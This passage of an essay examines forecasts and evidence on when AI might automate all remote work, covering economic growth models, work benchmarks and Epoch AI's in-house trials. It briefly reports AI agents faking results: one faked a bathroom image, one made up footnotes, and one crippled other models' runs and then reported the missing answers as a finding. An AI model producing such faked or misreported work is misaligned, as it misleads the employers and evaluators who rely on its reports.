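Forecasters are still naming different events. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028. They describe it as AI that can "automate all white-collar work" and also as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. The second description is much more demanding than full automation of remote work, since most remote jobs don't require a top expert. The forecast is about what AI can do and assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group's expectations have changed quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians ranging from November 2027 to January 2030 just for AI that could replace a leading developer's software engineers.

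Erdil's median in the November debate was 2040 for "full automation". On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, he had insisted he meant "literally everything" people can do remotely, which is a stricter standard than 99%. The 2040 date may also cover physical work, because he gave it along with predictions about robots folding laundry. If it does, his date for remote work alone should be earlier. In 2023 his median for 99% of fully remote jobs was around 2063, so his estimate has moved more than twenty years earlier in three years. He also told Patel there was about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, so he considers Kokotajlo's scenario a real possibility.

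The blogger Scott Alexander forecasts AI's ability and its use separately in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and AI has so far spread faster. He expects regulation to cause most of the long delays, but an AI that can set itself up in a company's systems could shorten the wait.

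Alexander's forecast is the easiest of these to use because it separates when work could be automated from when it actually is. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and more than half of jobs are automated by the late 2030s. A bookkeeper who wants to know when she might lose her job needs both dates.

### How much would the economy grow?

The milestone deserves to count as transformative only if automating remote work would change the whole economy. In his article for Epoch AI, Barnett estimated the effect with a standard formula for how two kinds of labour combine:

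> Y = A[aR^r + (1 − a)N^r]^(1/r)

Y is total output, R is the amount of remote labour and N is the amount of non-remote labour. A is the general level of technology, and a is the weight of remote labour. Barnett set this weight at 0.34, his estimate of the share of tasks that people can do remotely. He models AI workers as a huge increase in R.

The number r determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer kind holds output back. Barnett's example is farming, which shrank to 1–2% of the US economy because machines made it so productive. If the elasticity is above 1, a sector can grow in importance as it becomes more productive, as British textiles did during the industrial revolution.

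Suppose that R and N both start at 1, AI multiplies remote labour by 100, and half the displaced remote workers move to other jobs. These workers are 17% of the workforce and join the 66% already in those jobs, so N rises to 1.26. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, and output becomes 1 divided by (0.34/100 + 0.66/1.26), or about 1.9. If nobody changes jobs, output is 1.5. At an elasticity of 10, output rises about 31-fold, and the workers who change jobs make almost no difference.

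The next table gives results from the same steps for other values. These are also new calculations using Barnett's formula, each expressed as a multiple of the starting output.

| Elasticity | Remote labour × 10 | Remote labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 17 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 26 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 31 |

They agree with Barnett's own results. Assuming 100 to 1,000 times as much remote labour, he found that output would roughly double in his pessimistic case, with an elasticity of 0.5, and grow more than tenfold in his optimistic case, with an elasticity of 10. Over a decade, doubling means growth of about 7% a year, and a tenfold increase means more than 25%.

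Cotra's definition of transformative AI, an economy that doubles every two and a half years, implies a 16-fold increase over a decade. That requires an elasticity of nearly 2 if there is 100 times as much remote labour, and no elasticity in the table produces close to that increase if there is only ten times as much. The tenfold case may be more relevant at first, since even Li and Bye's highest figure for the best current models, 700 million workers for the whole world, is only seven times the number of US knowledge workers.

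Barnett drew his evidence for a high elasticity mainly from the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to working from home in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9%, and some of that fall was due to millions of people stopping work altogether. When he fitted the formula to US data since 2008, he got an elasticity of 12.9, which he said to take with "a huge grain of salt". This is weak evidence, because most people who went home kept doing the same tasks, so their move doesn't show whether more of one kind of work, such as accounting, can make up for less of another, such as bricklaying.

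Barnett acknowledged that the economy may have coped because a large share of work could already be done from home, and argued that automation would then still have a large effect. But the effect would be smaller than in his optimistic case. Even if remote work were 60% of the total, an elasticity of 0.5 would let output rise only about fourfold.

Barnett's other evidence was a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most were between 1 and 3, but correcting for publication bias suggested a value near 4. Skilled work is only a rough stand-in for remote work, since surgeons, for example, are highly skilled but must work in person. Still, Barnett's conclusion would hardly change if the value were 4 instead of 10.

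For a pessimistic lower bound, he used an elasticity of about 0.5, which economists often assume between food and everything else. He reasoned that few things are harder to replace than food. But inputs to production can be harder to substitute than consumer goods. At an elasticity of zero, output could rise by a factor of only 1.26, with all of the increase due to the workers who moved.

### Can a high elasticity last?

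A reply to Barnett raised the more basic objection that the elasticity may be high today but collapse when remote labour grows a hundredfold. Its example is an economy with an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, both of which use remote and in-person labour. Customers switch easily between the two firms' products, but neither firm can replace much of its in-person labour with remote labour. At first, cheap remote labour makes accounting cheaper and customers buy more of it, so remote labour appears to substitute easily for in-person labour in the economy as a whole. Once nearly everyone has moved into accounting, the accounting firm's own need for in-person labour limits how much more remote labour can add to output.

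In the reply's most severe case, the elasticity starts at about 10, yet output still stops growing at about 2.3 times its original level. In-person labour starts as 58% of all costs, and each unit of accounting needs 25% in-person labour. Even if remote labour is free and all in-person workers move to accounting, output can't exceed 0.58/0.25, or about 2.3, times its original level. The author meant remote labour to start at Barnett's 34% of costs, but the numbers in the example make it 42%. Correcting this raises the limit only to about 2.6.

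The example shows that an elasticity measured from small changes can't establish a thirtyfold gain, but it isn't a realistic estimate of the limit. It requires an elasticity of 44 between the two products, which means customers would have to treat accounts and houses as almost interchangeable. It also assumes that firms can never reorganise to use less in-person labour. In a milder version, where accounting needs only 1% in-person labour, output still grows about fiftyfold.

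The size of the effect therefore depends on how much in-person work is needed in the industries that do the most remote work, and Barnett's national figures don't measure that. His formula also leaves out machines, buildings and energy, which would slow growth, and any new technology AI might invent, which would speed it up. A roughly twofold gain is reasonably well supported if AI takes over remote work throughout the economy and many displaced workers find other jobs. The tenfold gain Barnett thinks probable requires in-person work to remain easy to replace far beyond anything economists have observed.

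## Judging how close AI is

The most direct evidence would come from trials like those in the draft question, in which AI does randomly chosen remote jobs for months at a time. In the bookkeeper's job, it would have to notice that an invoice was missing, chase the supplier for it, and remember in June what the owner had said in March. Nobody has published such trials, so anyone judging how close AI is has to rely on tests of smaller tasks and on employment data.

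Impressions of a new model are a poor way to judge how close AI is to automating all remote work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He added that this definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

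### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for paying clients. The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that didn't suit a standard test, such as local photography, which requires physical work, and search-engine optimisation, which takes time to show results. They then recruited 358 experienced freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each. They also commissioned a few projects and found others online. Finally, they removed unsuitable projects, including any that needed contact with the client, which left a set covering 23 categories.

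Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished version. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. In another, a tree-care company wants a 60-second animated advertisement. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some very long ones bring the averages up to 29 hours and $633.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three evaluators compare it with the professional's version, and each decides whether it meets the brief equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects the AI passes. Mazeika and colleagues preferred this overall judgment to a checklist because a design can satisfy every item on a list and still look amateurish. The evaluators agreed 94% of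 the time, but they averaged only 11 minutes per project, so they could easily have missed subtle faults in a week's work.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators found that about 46% of the AI submissions were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic, reached 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

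Some early reports, such as Clark's in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Thirty-five passes out of 218 is 16.1%, and 38 out of 240 is 15.8%, so the lower figure almost certainly covers all 240 projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard also gives 15.8%. The difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty due to chance. Even if the projects were a random sample, 38 passes out of 240 would be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 21%.

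Part of the sixfold rise came from giving agents more time and resources. In the first tests, agents had an hour and at most $30 of computing for each project. By July they had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 ($150 for the more expensive Fable 5), more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The models must have improved too, since Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in nearly the same conditions. The July results predate Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best rate at the end of 2026 is probably higher than 15.8%.

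AI graders are cheaper than human graders but don't yet give reliable scores. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI grader until it matched the human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models its scores were far too high, and it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% when people had given it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, which a grader could catch only by opening the 3D model and looking at the room. Any rapid rise in scores that depends on AI graders is therefore suspect.

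Forecasters who study software often track the length of tasks AI can complete and extrapolate the trend. This method doesn't work on the Remote Labor Index, where AI succeeds about as often on projects that took people a long time as on short ones. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A forecaster therefore can't predict when the milestone will arrive just by estimating when AI will manage three-month projects.

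Outsiders can't easily check results on the Remote Labor Index because the researchers keep 230 of its projects private to stop developers from training models on them. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark labels it "Not enough info".

### Office tasks

AI does much better on two other benchmarks of paid work than on the Remote Labor Index. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the three for Epoch AI.

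| Benchmark | Work | Average time for a person | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |

On GDPval, which OpenAI created, experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the 74% score counts ties with the professional. On APEX-Agents, an AI grader checks the answer against a list of facts. Checking facts is easier to do reliably than judging a design.

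Much of the gap comes from the kind of output required. The Remote Labor Index leans towards animation, 3D models and audio because evaluators needed to be able to judge the results by looking or listening, and AI is generally weaker at this work than at text. The agents also had to use less capable alternatives to Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360, which don't run on the Linux computers they were given. In one setup, agents relied on a separate video generator, and its faults, such as garbled lettering, appeared in their work. The bookkeeper's work is much closer to GDPval's tasks than to ring design, so AI's low score on freelance projects shouldn't reassure her much.

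Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, has since tested newer models on GDPval's public tasks and on its own extended version of GDPval. Fable 5 scored 78.6% on the public tasks and 65.3% on the extended version, while Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% and 61.8%. These scores may not be comparable with the earlier 74%. Harder tasks in the extended version could explain why both models scored lower on it, but not why Grok 4.6, which had the highest public score, fell behind Fable 5, which had the lowest. Some models may have become especially good at the public tasks.

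All three benchmarks differ from real jobs in ways that would matter even if AI scored 100%. The AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one set of files. It can't ask the client what they meant, and it doesn't have to know the company's policies or fit in with colleagues. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval also supply exactly the information the task needs, while APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, so the worker has to find the relevant ones. Brand and Burnham conclude that top scores would change jobs more than replace them. People would spend less time doing the work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results, as many programmers already do.

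This argument is convincing for an employee whose tasks depend on what colleagues are doing. It is weaker for a freelancer who receives a brief and returns a file, because the Remote Labor Index tests almost exactly that kind of work. Mazeika and colleagues think that AI able to do all current remote work would probably have general skills that let it learn new jobs, unlike earlier machines built for a single task. But they accept that an AI with a perfect score could still be worse than people at work the index leaves out, such as tutoring and project management.

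AI agents can also get much of a task right without finishing it. OSWorld 2.0 is a set of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and involve programs such as Slack and websites for things like insurance claims. Clark reports that the best agent, based on Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Fable 5 led another benchmark, made up of 91 knowledge-work tasks, but fully solved just 3% of them. The Decoder reports that the stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources, so an employer would have to check all of that work before using it.

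### One organisation's work

Epoch AI's staff have tested AI on their own jobs, under conditions that include some features of a workplace missing from the benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models 11 tasks of the kind Epoch does regularly. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart list five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

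The best models in October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They did well at coding and data analysis but worse on tasks that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' responses so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still drew a chart too cluttered to read easily.

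A manager would reject or send back every one of these tasks, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the work. The score is also a poor measure of how much remains, since the missing 35% may be the hardest part. However, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can do keeps a test challenging but hides progress, which is another reason to keep the list fixed.

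In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others. None met Epoch's standard for employees, even though the two in the title lead Epoch's index of general AI capabilities. This is good evidence that AI hasn't reached the milestone. It is less useful for judging how far away the milestone is, because a few tasks at one research organisation can't represent remote work in general.

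Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried AI on three of his own tasks in February 2026. One agent rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the results were wrong. Another wrote an article from survey data, and after about forty comments from Ho the draft still had so many errors that he would rather have started again. A third copied a finished article onto a publishing site and made up the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 50% chance of being able to rebuild the website by late 2027, copy the finished article by mid-2028, and write the survey article by late 2028 or early 2029.

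Ho didn't expect to lose his job by then, Epoch AI's article explains, because he would move on to work that AI still couldn't do. If AI wrote better podcast questions, for example, he could concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He found the article easier to produce than the website, but expected AI to take longer to learn to produce it. The remote jobs that are hardest for people may therefore not be the last ones AI learns to do.

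### Surveys and employment

Employment data cover far more of the economy than any of these tests, but they show where people have automated work, not what AI could do. In a survey of 1,106 employed US adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. The result, from August 2026 and reported on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, suggests that AI is already replacing some paid work. But it doesn't show how much, because someone who used to send a contractor one short translation a month counts the same as someone who has replaced all their contractors with AI.

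A fall in employment would be more dramatic evidence, but it could have many causes. If a company's call centre loses a tenth of its staff, AI may have taken over the calls, or the company may have moved them to a cheaper country, improved its website, or lost customers. Even if AI is responsible, it may handle only the simple calls and leave the difficult ones to the remaining staff. The company would then need fewer people, although AI could not do the whole of any one person's job.

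Steady employment doesn't show that AI can't do the work. A shop owner may keep his bookkeeper because he trusts her or hasn't had time to try anything else. Cheaper work can also increase demand. If AI halves the cost of answering a call, a company may start offering support at night and employ as many people as before.

Individual firms would provide better evidence of how close AI is than total employment. Clark expects organisations with few or no people to take over parts of the economy by outcompeting firms whose staff don't use AI. If an accounting firm ran for a year without accountants and kept its clients, that would be strong evidence that AI can do accountants' jobs, whatever happened to total employment. But it wouldn't show whether AI can do other jobs, and the first firms to try this would probably be those with the easiest work.

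### How many jobs to test

A random sample avoids that problem. Suppose AI can do a share *p* of remote jobs, and an examiner tests it on *n* jobs drawn at random. The chance that it passes all of them is *p*^*n*. For an AI that can do exactly 99% of jobs, the chance of passing 299 in a row is 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so an examiner needs about 300 passes in a row to be 95% confident that an AI can do at least 99% of jobs.

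The test can allow a few failures if the sample is larger. This table shows how many jobs the examiner needs for 95% confidence.

| Share of jobs AI can do | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The draft question proposed earlier uses 500 jobs and requires 495 passes. By this stricter standard, 495 passes would support a claim of only about 97.9%, and the examiner could claim 99% only if the AI failed at most one job. The stricter standard can also reject an AI that is good enough, since one that could really do 99.5% of jobs would have only about a 22% chance of passing 299 in a row.

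The graders would also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly rejected 1% of good work, an AI that did every job perfectly would have only a 5% chance of passing all 299. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index disagree more than 1% of the time. An examiner would need an appeals process for doubtful failures, and would have to check passes just as carefully to avoid favouring the AI.

Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would fall slightly short of demonstrating full automation. If its 240 projects were a random sample, passing them all would show with 95% confidence that AI can complete at least about 98.8% of such projects. But the sample isn't random, because the Remote Labor Index excludes whole categories of work and the freelancers chose which old projects to sell. The calculation also covers projects rather than jobs, so it doesn't directly measure the share of remote workers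 AI could replace.

A national statistics agency could draw a proper sample, because it already surveys employers. An independent testing organisation could run the trials. AI developers could supply their models but shouldn't choose the jobs or the graders. The AI might be fairly cheap. The $150 budget for Fable 5 works out at about $5 per hour of human work on the average freelance project. At that rate, three months of work in each of 299 jobs would cost roughly $800,000. Having three reviewers spend a week on each job would take about 900 person-weeks and probably cost more than the AI.

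Employers' reluctance to share their data would still be the main obstacle, but an examiner wouldn't need all 299 jobs at once. A test that allows no failures can stop at the first failure, and an AI that could do 70% of remote jobs would on average fail by the third or fourth job.
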